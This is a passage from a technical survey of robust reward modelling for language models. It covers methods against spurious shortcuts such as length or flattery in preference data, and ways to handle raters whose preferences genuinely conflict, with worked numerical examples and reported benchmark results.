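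Wu and colleagues describe the extra computation for Dr. DPO as negligible, since it changes one line of code. WDPO's penalty contains a gradient, so training requires differentiating twice. Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO on their largest model because they had limited computing power. On a 1-billion-parameter model and two H100 processors, TPO's group weights added about 3.5 minutes to DPO training. All three parts of TPO together added about 15 minutes, most of it spent shifting the prompts' representations.

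Tuning can take far longer than a single run. Trying five upweighting factors for JTT with each of three reference models takes 15 final runs, or 90 hours at six hours each, plus the time to train the reference models. Trying five radii for DRO takes 30 hours. The results of Mandal and colleagues suggest repeating each setting several times as well, because a single run at ρ = 0.4 would have made the worst-case objective look like a clear success.

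## What information can replace the missing labels?

A developer can't tell from pooled features and labels which features are safe to rely on, so without group labels they have to add other information. This can be a variable recorded with each pair, new pairs constructed so that the correct label is known, a list of suspected shortcuts, raters' reasons or a small trusted dataset. Constructed pairs have produced the largest gains on reward models so far, but constructing them requires a judgment, often a language model's, about what makes an answer good.

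### Recorded variables

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose alongside their impossibility theorem, infers environments from a side variable Z, such as the time or place at which each example was collected. A small network ρ reads only Z and gives each example a probability of belonging to each of K environments. ZIN then solves

minimise over Φ and w, maximise over ρ and w₁, …, w_K: R(w, Φ) + γ · Σₖ [Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ)],

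where R is the loss on all the data, Rₖ is environment k's contribution to it, w is a classifier shared by all environments and wₖ is a classifier fitted to environment k alone. If the features in Φ relate to the label in the same way everywhere, a separate classifier brings no improvement and the bracket is zero. EIIL also searches for the most revealing split, but it can place each example freely. ZIN's network sees only Z, so it can't split the data by label or by a model's mistakes.

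Suppose Z reveals the source of each pair in the length-and-accuracy example, and the accuracy story is true, so length predicts the label better in one source than in the other. A score based on length alone has a loss of 0.423 with one shared coefficient and 0.413 with a separate coefficient for each source, so its penalty is 0.010γ. A score based on accuracy alone has no penalty. But the signal is weak, and γ must exceed about 24 for accuracy alone to beat a score that uses both features.

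Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant features under two conditions, given a flexible enough model and some further assumptions about the features:

- Once the invariant features are known, Z says nothing more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some split based on Z changes that feature's relation to the label.

The ZIN paper also shows that the method fails if either condition does not hold. The proofs cover choosing among given features and linear combinations of them, but not the features that a large network learns.

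In the simulation where EIIL did much worse than ordinary training, ZIN used time as its side variable, Z, and reached 85.4% in the worst test environment, close to the 85.5% for IRM with the true environments. On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, with gender as the shortcut. ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one recorded attribute as Z, no better than ordinary training, but 67.3% with seven attributes, such as age and eyeglasses. IRM reached 75.0% using gender itself. On satellite images from an unseen continent, ZIN reached 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate data. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to climate data containing direct information about the label.

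Lin and colleagues did not test preference data, but preference datasets often record something that could serve as Z.

| Recorded variable | What it might expose | How it might violate the first condition |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | Shortcuts that depend on how the pairs were collected | Some datasets have more wrong labels than others |
| Collection wave | Habits of one set of raters | New raters may want different things |
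| The two models that wrote the answers, without saying which won | Preference for a model's style | Some models' answers are harder to compare |
| Topic or origin of the prompt | Shortcuts that work only for some requests | Raters may judge accuracy better on some topics |

The first condition is hard to meet. If raters in one source were simply more careful than those in the other, accuracy would predict the label better in that source, and ZIN could discard accuracy. This is a realistic risk when the source dataset serves as Z, because estimated rates of wrong labels differ widely between public preference datasets.

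A developer can also create environments by rewording prompts. If a language model writes several versions of one prompt, each version can serve as a known environment, and the better answer should be the same in all of them. This can expose a reward model that favours answers repeating the user's exact words, but not one that relies on length, because the two answers stay the same and length agrees with the label equally often in every version.

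### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, create new comparisons by moving answers between prompts. For each prompt, they borrow the chosen and rejected answers from two other randomly selected prompts. Together with the prompt's own two answers, this gives six answers and 15 possible comparisons, one of which is the original pair. They label the other 14 by rule:

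- In eight comparisons, one answer belongs to the prompt and the other is borrowed. The prompt's own answer wins, even if raters originally rejected it.
- In six comparisons, both answers are borrowed, and the label is a tie.

The longer answer is equally likely to be the borrowed one or the prompt's own, so length predicts the winner only about half the time in the first eight comparisons. The same is true of formatting, stock phrases and any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, so nobody has to identify the shortcut.

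Liu and colleagues prove that these comparisons remove the influence of such features. But the proof relies on their causal model, in which a feature's influence is the same whether or not the answers fit the prompt. A network could learn to pick the relevant answer if there is only one, to call a tie if there is none, and to pick the longer answer if both are relevant. This rule fits all 14 new comparisons but still relies on length in every original pair. The causal model also excludes flattery that consists of agreeing with the user's opinion, because such flattery depends on the prompt.

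The method nevertheless worked well in their experiments. They started with 700,000 pairs, trained an ordinary reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, and used it to discard the new comparisons that were too easy. They then trained the robust model on the remaining 2.4 million comparisons in total. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% with the ordinary model to 84.2% with the robust one. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the hard chat comparisons but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. When each model was used to pick the best of 64 answers, the chosen answers averaged 2,992 characters with the ordinary model and 1,770 with the robust one.

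Leaving the ties out of the reward model's training data seems to have made little difference. The language model trained with that reward model wrote answers averaging 1,722 characters, compared with 1,723 when the ties were included, and its length-adjusted win rate was less than one point lower.

### Answers edited along known qualities

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2026) uses a language model to construct more specific comparisons. Its method, CROME, first asks the language model which qualities matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites the rejected answer to improve one of these qualities, or the chosen answer to make one worse. CROME labels the version with more of that quality as preferred. It also pairs existing answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties, much as RRM does.

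CROME doesn't require the developer to list any shortcuts, but it relies on a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good. It assumes that these lists are right and that each rewrite mainly changes the intended quality. Srivastava and colleagues tested the first assumption by replacing the listed qualities with emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice, and accuracy on RewardBench was much lower.

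They compared CROME with ordinary training and their own version of RRM, using the same base model. The table shows each method's accuracy. The last two rows cover RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer is shorter by at least the stated number of tokens (words or parts of words).

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, model that compares two answers directly | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
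| RewardBench, Bradley–Terry model | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 58.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Correct answer at least 20 tokens shorter | 65.3% | 68.6% | 83.1% |
| Correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

The last two rows come closest to measuring worst-group accuracy for a length shortcut, and there CROME leads RRM by a large margin, about 15 points. However, one of the paper's example rewrites makes an answer more concise. Where the language model lists conciseness as a quality, CROME directly teaches the reward model that shorter answers can be better, so the result is only partly evidence about shortcuts that nobody has named.

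CROME's gains are uneven elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, it did worse than ordinary training on precise instructions (31.9% vs. 33.8%) and mathematics (61.8% vs. 63.9%). With the Bradley–Terry model, it scored 3.3 points below RRM on the hard chat comparisons.

CROME also had higher average accuracy on reWordBench (73.1%) than RRM (64.7%) or ordinary training (60.0%). reWordBench paraphrases benchmark examples or adds irrelevant text and code while keeping their meaning. Srivastava and colleagues also tried using paraphrases as ties in training, but ties with unrelated questions led to higher accuracy on RewardBench.

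RRM did not shorten answers in these experiments as it had in the original ones. Language models trained with RRM's reward model wrote answers with an average length of 3,774, compared with 3,572 for an ordinarily trained reward model and 3,445 for CROME's. The original RRM experiments used different training data, and the difference in results suggests that borrowed answers don't reliably remove a preference for length.

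### Pairs labelled as equally good

Ties between two good answers to the same prompt address the weakness in RRM's ties, since both answers are relevant. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and one is longer. With m as the longer answer's score minus the shorter one's, the loss on a tie is

−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

This is the average of the ordinary losses for the two possible labels, so a developer can also add the pair twice with opposite labels. The loss is smallest at m = 0.

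In the length-and-accuracy example, ordinary training gives length a coefficient of 1.73, so m = 1.73. Training pushes this coefficient up with a force of 1 − σ(1.73) = 0.15 if the label favours the longer answer, and down with a force of σ(1.73) = 0.85 if it favours the shorter one. The average is a downward push of 0.35, or ½ tanh(m/2) in general. The two answers are equally accurate, so the tie doesn't directly affect the coefficient of accuracy.

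The original pairs keep pushing the coefficient of length up, so the result depends on how many ties there are.

| Ties per 100 original pairs | Coefficient of accuracy | Coefficient of length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 1.04 | 0.19 |

With more than about 45 ties per 100 pairs, the reward model scores the more accurate answer higher when the two features conflict. Ties can't overshoot as JTT does, because their effect disappears as the coefficient approaches zero. A developer can also give a few ties more weight instead of collecting many.

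In the length example, these ties would be wrong as a record of the raters' preferences, since the raters do prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers. But labelling the answers as equal adds the missing information that length shouldn't count. The same label also discourages the reward model from relying on any other feature that differs between the answers, even one nobody has noticed.

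*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies which ties to use when a developer can train on only some of them. Its rule, which needs little compute, is to train a model on the original pairs, score every available tie and keep those whose two answers differ most in score, because training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores both answers equally. The paper proves that no other rule based only on score differences does better on average for simple linear models, provided that the ties' spurious differences follow a normal distribution and the ties have a small total weight.

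They tested the rule by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model recommended one of two hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated with quality in the training data. In the second, the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis. The test data reversed both correlations. The table shows test accuracy with 500 ties.

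| Task | Randomly chosen ties | Ties with the largest score differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones.

These ties were reliable because the experimenters knew which features were irrelevant. They replaced the irrelevant details of the better hotel with another hotel's, or removed the emojis from the safer answer. With real answers, someone has to judge whether two answers are equally good, and the selection rule could then do harm. If one answer in a supposed tie is actually better and the model's scores reflect this, the score difference will be large, so the rule will tend to select these mistaken ties.

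Biased raters are also a problem. If a rater likes length enough to judge a longer but slightly less accurate answer equal to a shorter, more accurate one, training will reproduce that rater's trade-off between length and accuracy. Moya and colleagues leave the question of how to construct reliable ties to future work.

### Separating shortcuts from quality inside the model

Ye and colleagues propose another approach, Preference-based Reward Invariance for Shortcut Mitigation (PRISM, unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name), which changes how the reward model uses the original pairs. The developer has to name each shortcut in advance and provide a way to measure it. Ye and colleagues computed length and variety of vocabulary with simple programs, and had GPT-4o rate answers from 0 to 10 for flattery, creativity and helpfulness.

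PRISM changes the Bradley–Terry loss in two ways:

−log σ(Δ − λ₁K) + λ₂ · (sum of squared correlations between the reward and each shortcut score).

K is between 0 and 1 and is highest when the two answers have similar shortcut scores, so the first change requires a slightly larger margin on those pairs. The second penalises the model if its scores correlate with a shortcut across a batch. Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1, so the first change shifts the margin by at most 0.1, and the correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

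If a shortcut also correlates with quality, as length may, the penalty can remove some useful signal. Using helpfulness as a shortcut score is especially hard to justify, since a reward model is supposed to reward helpful answers.

PRISM raised average accuracy on RewardBench to 87.8%. Ye and colleagues list 83.6% for ordinary training on the same base model, but the four category scores they give for it average 84.7%, so the gain is about three points. On RM-Bench, PRISM averaged 71.0%, against 70.1% for the next best model. On its hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, PRISM scored 46.9%, while another model scored 53.0%. Ye and colleagues also report a near-zero correlation between reward and length, but this evidently doesn't guarantee good rankings when style is misleading.

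CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut. It divides the network's representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only the first. A second predictor is trained to predict the preference from the other part, and training changes the representation to make that prediction fail. Other loss terms limit how much information the first part holds and ensure the two parts together preserve the original representation.

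In the length-and-accuracy example, these rules would not remove length. Length helps to predict the label, so the reward loss favours keeping it in the first part. If length were in the other part, the second predictor could use it to predict the label, and training would push it out. CausalRM can discard details that don't help to predict preferences, but shortcuts do help in the training data.

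Even so, CausalRM did well on a test with an artificial shortcut. In the training data, 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones began with "Sure, here is the response:". In the test data, 30% of both began this way. Training on this data instead of unaltered data lowered average accuracy on the main test sets by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM, and 1.7 for CausalRM. InfoRM is an earlier method that limits the information in the representation but doesn't divide it, so much of the robustness may come from that limit. The test was also milder than the CMNIST one, because it removed the link between the phrase and the label instead of reversing it.

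When no artificial shortcut was added, CausalRM raised dialogue accuracy from 70.6% to 72.3% on test data similar to the training data, and from 59.7% to 62.3% on other datasets. These gains are modest, and none of the figures measures worst-group accuracy.

Knowing who rated each pair could help such methods. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a representation can isolate the features that matter if either the shortcut is named or the data come from sufficiently varied, identified raters. The result for varied raters assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of hidden features, that every rater cares about all the features that matter, and that no shortcut influences every rater. The last assumption fails if, for example, all raters like long answers, in which case length will still look like part of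 quality.

Their experiments cover only named shortcuts. When the shortcut was agreement phrases such as "Yes, you are right.", their method's accuracy on the worst of several test mixtures was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores.

### Raters' reasons and trusted examples

Raters can also explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* describes ReCouPLe, a method that learns rewards from raters' comparisons of agents' behaviour and their written reasons. It turns a reason, such as "avoids collisions", into a direction in the model's feature space and trains the reward model to score behaviour mainly along that direction. Different tasks can share a reason, and agents trained with these rewards performed up to twice as well as the baselines on new tasks.

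In the length-and-accuracy example, the reason "more accurate" would show that accuracy drove the preference, provided that raters know and report their real reasons. A rater swayed by length might sincerely write that the longer answer was "more thorough". That reason would seem to endorse length, and the reward model would learn to favour it.

Developers who have a small trusted dataset don't need explanations. The method in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* learns weights for the training pairs so that the resulting reward model does well on the trusted data. It trains the model, calculates how the loss on the trusted data would change if each pair had slightly more weight, adjusts the weights and repeats. To reduce computation, the method can update the weights after each segment of a training run. It can also learn a rule that sets a pair's weight from its features,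 and developers can apply that rule to new pairs. They can also use weights learned with a small model to train a larger one.

If length didn't predict the winner in the trusted pairs, this method would give more weight to training pairs in which the longer answer lost. JTT makes the same correction, but here the trusted data determine its size and direction. If longer answers really were better in the trusted data, the reward model would still rely on length. The method protects only the situations and groups that the trusted data represent.

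The main experiment used 155,577 pairs from users of the chatbot comparison site Arena, with 6,796 trusted pairs about science, mathematics and programming. On a separate test set from the same domain, the learned weights reduced the loss by 15% to 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that selected a subset of the training data. The 15% reduction implies that the unweighted loss was about 0.68, barely below the 0.69 of a reward model that gives every answer the same score. Some of the improvement may come from less overconfident scores rather than better rankings.

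### What each kind of information costs

The table compares the methods with the alternative of labelling a sample by group. RRM's figure is based on the same assumption as the earlier estimates, that scoring a pair takes a third as long as training on it.

| Information | Must someone name the shortcut? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Side variable (ZIN) | No | Little if already recorded, but often impossible to recover later |
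| Borrowed answers (RRM) | No | Nearly seven times the computation of ordinary training |
| Edited answers (CROME) | No, but a language model must name good qualities | Up to ten rewrites per pair, plus checking |
| Ties | No, if the answers differ in many ways | Finding or writing equally good answers |
| Shortcut scores (PRISM) | Yes | Two ratings per pair for each shortcut that a program can't measure |
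| Divided representation (CausalRM) | No | Small extra networks, but no new information about the pairs |
| Written reasons (ReCouPLe) | No | A short explanation from the rater |
| Trusted examples (learned weights) | No | 3,000 to 6,796 trusted pairs in the experiments, plus repeated training |
| Group labels on a sample | Yes | Depends on how rare the group is |

Labeling groups by length takes almost no time, so none of the substitutes would be faster. Labeling flattery requires someone to read the answers. If checking a pair takes half a minute, finding 300 examples takes about 25 hours for a group that makes up 10% of the data and 250 hours for one that makes up 1%, although a language model could reduce this by picking out likely examples first. Writing and checking 500 ties at five minutes each would take about 42 hours, so ties can take less time than labels for a rare group.

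However, a labelled sample and ties are not interchangeable. A labelled sample can help train the model, measure worst-group accuracy and guide the choice of settings. Ties can reduce reliance on a shortcut that nobody has noticed, which labelling for known groups is not designed to do. A developer who can obtain both could train on ties that differ in many ways and keep the labelled sample for tuning and testing.

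## What if the hidden groups want different things?

The methods described so far assume that each preference pair has one better answer, even if some raters pick the wrong one. When groups of people want opposite things, no weighting of the data can produce a single reward model that is right for everyone, and the weights determine whose preferences count. Pooled vote counts don't show whether the minority made mistakes, had no real preference or wanted something else.

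### A 70–30 split

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to a prompt and 30% prefer answer B, and each rater would choose the same way every time. The Bradley–Terry loss is then smallest at these scores:

| Weight of each vote for B | A's score minus B's score | Loss for A's supporters | Loss for B's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 7/3 (both groups count equally) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
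| 5 | −0.76 | 1.15 | 0.38 |

Ordinary training favours A, equal weighting gives a tie, and larger weights favour B. Every change that helps one group hurts the other.

Finding the groups doesn't resolve their disagreement. If JTT's reference model ranks A higher, its error set consists of exactly the votes for B, so it identifies the minority perfectly. But upweighting those votes only moves the result down the table. Group DRO produces the tie, as does CVaR at any α up to 0.6.

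### Why did 30% of raters choose B?

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous two-way votes can't distinguish between several explanations for the same split. In each of the populations below, option A gets 70% of the votes.

| Explanation | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | Two people give different answers | Share choosing "no preference" if offered |
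|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: everyone picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Stable split: 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Forced choice: 40% prefer A, and 60% have no preference and pick at random | 30% | 42% | 60% |

The right response depends on why raters disagree. A developer might average out noise, give different answers to people who consistently disagree, and ask more questions when most raters have no preference.

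Asking the same person twice reveals stable disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues use "persistent disagreement" to mean the variance between people in how strongly they lean towards A. The rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts themselves, equals half of this variance. But repeated questions can't separate indifference from fleeting preferences. The 60% in the last row would contradict themselves just as often if they had real preferences that changed at random. Only a "no preference" option would distinguish the two.

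Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, with 512 anonymous votes on each pair of answers. Most preference datasets have one vote per pair. But the difference between the two disagreement rates can be averaged over many pairs. A developer could collect three votes on each of 1,000 pairs, two from the same person, and estimate how much of the overall disagreement is stable. The estimate would be too high if people remembered their first answer and repeated it.

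### How ordinary training settles conflicts

When a prompt has more than two possible answers, the other answers can affect how A and B rank. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled votes ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the votes against the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can give each answer any score.

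Suppose there are two more answers, C and D. A's supporters rank the answers A, B, C, D, and B's supporters rank them B, C, D, A. A gets 70% of the votes against every alternative. B gets 30% against A and 100% against C and D, which averages 77%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, even though 70% of people prefer A to B.

A's supporters could reverse this result by falsely ranking B last, which would lower B's average to 30% and make A win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. DPO trains without a separate reward model but has the same problem, since it also follows the Borda count, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

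Votes also don't measure how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly have high incomes and don't want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain ten. Mentioning them then helps by 1.2 units on average, although 80% vote against it. If the gain were only two units, the votes would be the same, but mentioning the grants would do harm on average.

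Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ordinary training recovers it when the hidden differences between people affect every answer independently and to the same degree. That condition fails for the Pell Grants because they matter far more to some users than to others.

### Predicting a range of scores

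Distributional preference learning (DPL), the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the loss when raters choose A over B is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. DPL needs no rater identities. A wide range of scores suggests that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects how people judge the answer.

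They tested DPL on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain, and found 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. DPL therefore detected the conflict without labels showing which instructions each rater had followed.

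The predicted range can also be used to make a reward model more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Ranking answers by DPL's mean score raised this to 31% or 32%, depending on the version. Ranking them by the bottom 1% of their predicted range lowered it to 20% or 13%, but accuracy on helpfulness was about two points below the ordinary model's.

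DPL can show where raters disagree, but it doesn't identify groups or explain the disagreement. In the 70–30 example, the loss is smallest whenever the difference between the means is 0.52 times the combined standard deviation, so a small difference with little variation fits as well as a large difference with a lot of variation. Either could come from careless raters.

### Can hidden types be recovered from comparisons?

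Without further assumptions, a developer can't identify the hidden types of rater from pooled comparisons, however many they collect. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But the best compromise is B in the first population and A in the second, because those are the answers nobody ranks last.

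Asking raters to choose the best of the three would distinguish the two populations, since nobody in the first would pick B and half of the second would. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that three-way preferences are necessary when raters differ in ways the data don't record.

Assuming that each type follows its own Bradley–Terry model makes recovery more plausible. Two types ranking n answers have 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 score differences for each type, plus the share of raters in the first type. The votes provide one vote share for each pair of answers, or n(n − 1)/2 in total, which exceeds the number of unknowns only when a prompt has at least five answers.

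Even then, some parameter values may be impossible to recover. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) therefore defines "generic" identifiability, which allows exceptions that have zero probability when the parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) contrasts this with strict identifiability, where the only ambiguity allowed is how the types are numbered. Most preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, so a method has to assume that each type's tastes carry over across prompts.

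Knowing which votes came from the same person helps much more. Suppose each type's reward model predicts its own members' choices 80% of the time and the other type's 20% of the time. A method that assigned a rater to a type from one vote would be wrong 20% of the time, compared with 6% for five votes and 0.4% for 15.

### Learning several reward functions

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses rater identities in this way but doesn't need group labels. It fits several reward models with expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts all of that rater's choices and retraining each reward model on its assigned raters' choices. A language model is then trained to maximise the lowest average reward among the groups, minus the usual KL penalty.

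In the 70–30 example, if both groups cared equally, the language model would give each answer half the time. But comparing the groups' rewards requires a common scale. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so an arbitrary shift in one group's scores can make the other group appear worse off.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences. Their lower bound on the shortfall rises as the group gets smaller. The theorem doesn't guarantee that EM finds the right groups.

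In the main test, GPT-4 simulated 60 raters, and EM sorted them into the correct two groups after four rounds. Ordinary reward models' accuracy on the second group's preferences fell from 70% when the groups were equal in size to 42% when the first group was ten times as large.

After training with the max-min objective, the language model beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's preferences and 60.0% by the second group's. With a single reward model trained on equal groups, the figures were 56.0% and 52.0%. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about seven points. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The method satisfied both groups, but their wishes didn't conflict, since a review can be both positive and short.

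*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs several votes on each pair but no rater identities. It learns a weighted set of reward functions so that the weighted share of functions preferring each answer matches the share of raters who do. In the 70–30 example, one function with a weight of 0.7 would prefer A and another with a weight of 0.3 would prefer B. The method fits the first function to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error.

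Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of about 1/ε functions can achieve a mean squared error of ε. Removing functions that disagree with almost everyone adds only limited error. However, finding a perfectly matched set is computationally hard in the worst case, so their training procedure is not guaranteed to find one.

On four datasets, sets of two to four functions matched the vote shares better than any single function that always picks a winner. That baseline is weak, because an ordinary reward model also outputs probabilities and gives A exactly 70% in the 70–30 example. The set's advantage over an ordinary reward model is that each function can represent a consistent point of view and can be used to train its own language model. The functions ranked answers differently, but without rater identities Halpern and colleagues could not check whether any of them matched a real group. Their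 theory assumes that each rater has fixed preferences, so if a quarter of votes were random errors, the set would include functions that prefer worse answers.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines four reward networks, or experts, to judge the behaviour of simulated robots. A small router network sets the experts' weights for each recorded movement, and a penalty discourages it from relying on only one expert. The method needs no rater identities and has no formal guarantee.

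PrefMoE's router receives the movement but no information about the rater, so the model still gives each movement the same score for everyone. It could learn that people value stability in one situation and speed in another, but it could not satisfy both groups if raters split 70–30 over the same movement.

On six locomotion tasks, robots trained with PrefMoE averaged 84.3 points, compared with 77.4 for the same design with one expert. The gap was negligible when the labels came from 10 people instead of 100, which suggests that the additional experts helped with disagreement, though their extra parameters may also have contributed. Yuan and colleagues argue that additional experts help only when raters differ, but their evidence is inconsistent. They write that one expert did better on a medium-sized maze, where they expected little disagreement, but in their results table PrefMoE scored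 65.1 points and the single expert 60.4.

### What does knowing the group add?

If a system knows which group a user belongs to, it can give A to the 70% and B to the 30%, so everyone gets the answer they prefer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop this idea into a method called GLHF. It needs each user's group memberships during training and use, but only one comparison per user. Groups can overlap. The method learns a probability for each answer on a fixed list.

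Brodkey and colleagues measure distortion, the average benefit a group would get from its own best fixed mixture of answers divided by the benefit it actually gets. A value of 1 matches that best mixture. As the data grow, GLHF's distortion for every named group is at most

(β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

where benefits range from 0 to 1 and β measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. This limit is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 4. It gets worse as choices become more reliable, because people who always pick their favourite reveal nothing about how much they care. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the method is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

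The main test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a method that learned one mixture for everyone. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so the single mixture was worse for the worst-off group than random choice. In a second test, with ratings of written answers by simulated people, the figures were 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for the single mixture.

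Group labels can be useful even if they are available only during training. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model for each group, then train one model to reproduce all of their margins. The final model receives the user's identity and past choices instead of a group label. On one dataset, minority accuracy rose from 31.5% with ordinary training to 74.5%, while majority accuracy stayed at about 79%. Reweighting the groups raised minority accuracy to 72.7% but lowered majority accuracy to 76.4%. Such a gain for one group with almost no loss for the other is possible only because the model has information about the user.

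A new user has no past choices, so a system has to learn from a few examples. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple one-layer transformer can remain biased however many of a new person's choices it receives. They use response times to indicate how strong each preference is. Their theorem is narrower than their claim that adaptation from choices alone is impossible. Under their assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on enough of one person's choices would recover that person's preferences.

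### Should the worst-off group come first?

The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* teaches that every technical choice in preference learning is also a choice about fairness. Average-loss training, for example, gives each vote equal weight, which lets a permanent minority lose every time. Chakraborty and colleagues instead appeal to the egalitarian rule that a society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off members. Their argument is strongest in cases like the Pell Grants, where a few people have a lot to gain and the others lose little.

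The argument against group DRO is that it ignores the size of the worst-off group. If only 1% of raters preferred B, it would still produce a tie, raising the average loss from 0.06 to 0.69. The result also depends on how the groups are defined, so a developer could change it by splitting one group into two. A collection of random labelling errors could even qualify as the worst-off group. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Giving more weight to dissatisfied people also gives people a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

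Protecting the worst-off group therefore seems easier to justify when there is independent evidence that its members have more at stake. Pooled votes can't supply that evidence, but a developer could ask raters how much each choice matters to them. For differences in taste, such as whether answers should be long or short, letting users choose avoids the conflict. Halpern and colleagues suggest that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's opinions, although they note that an answer that seems neutral can still be biased.
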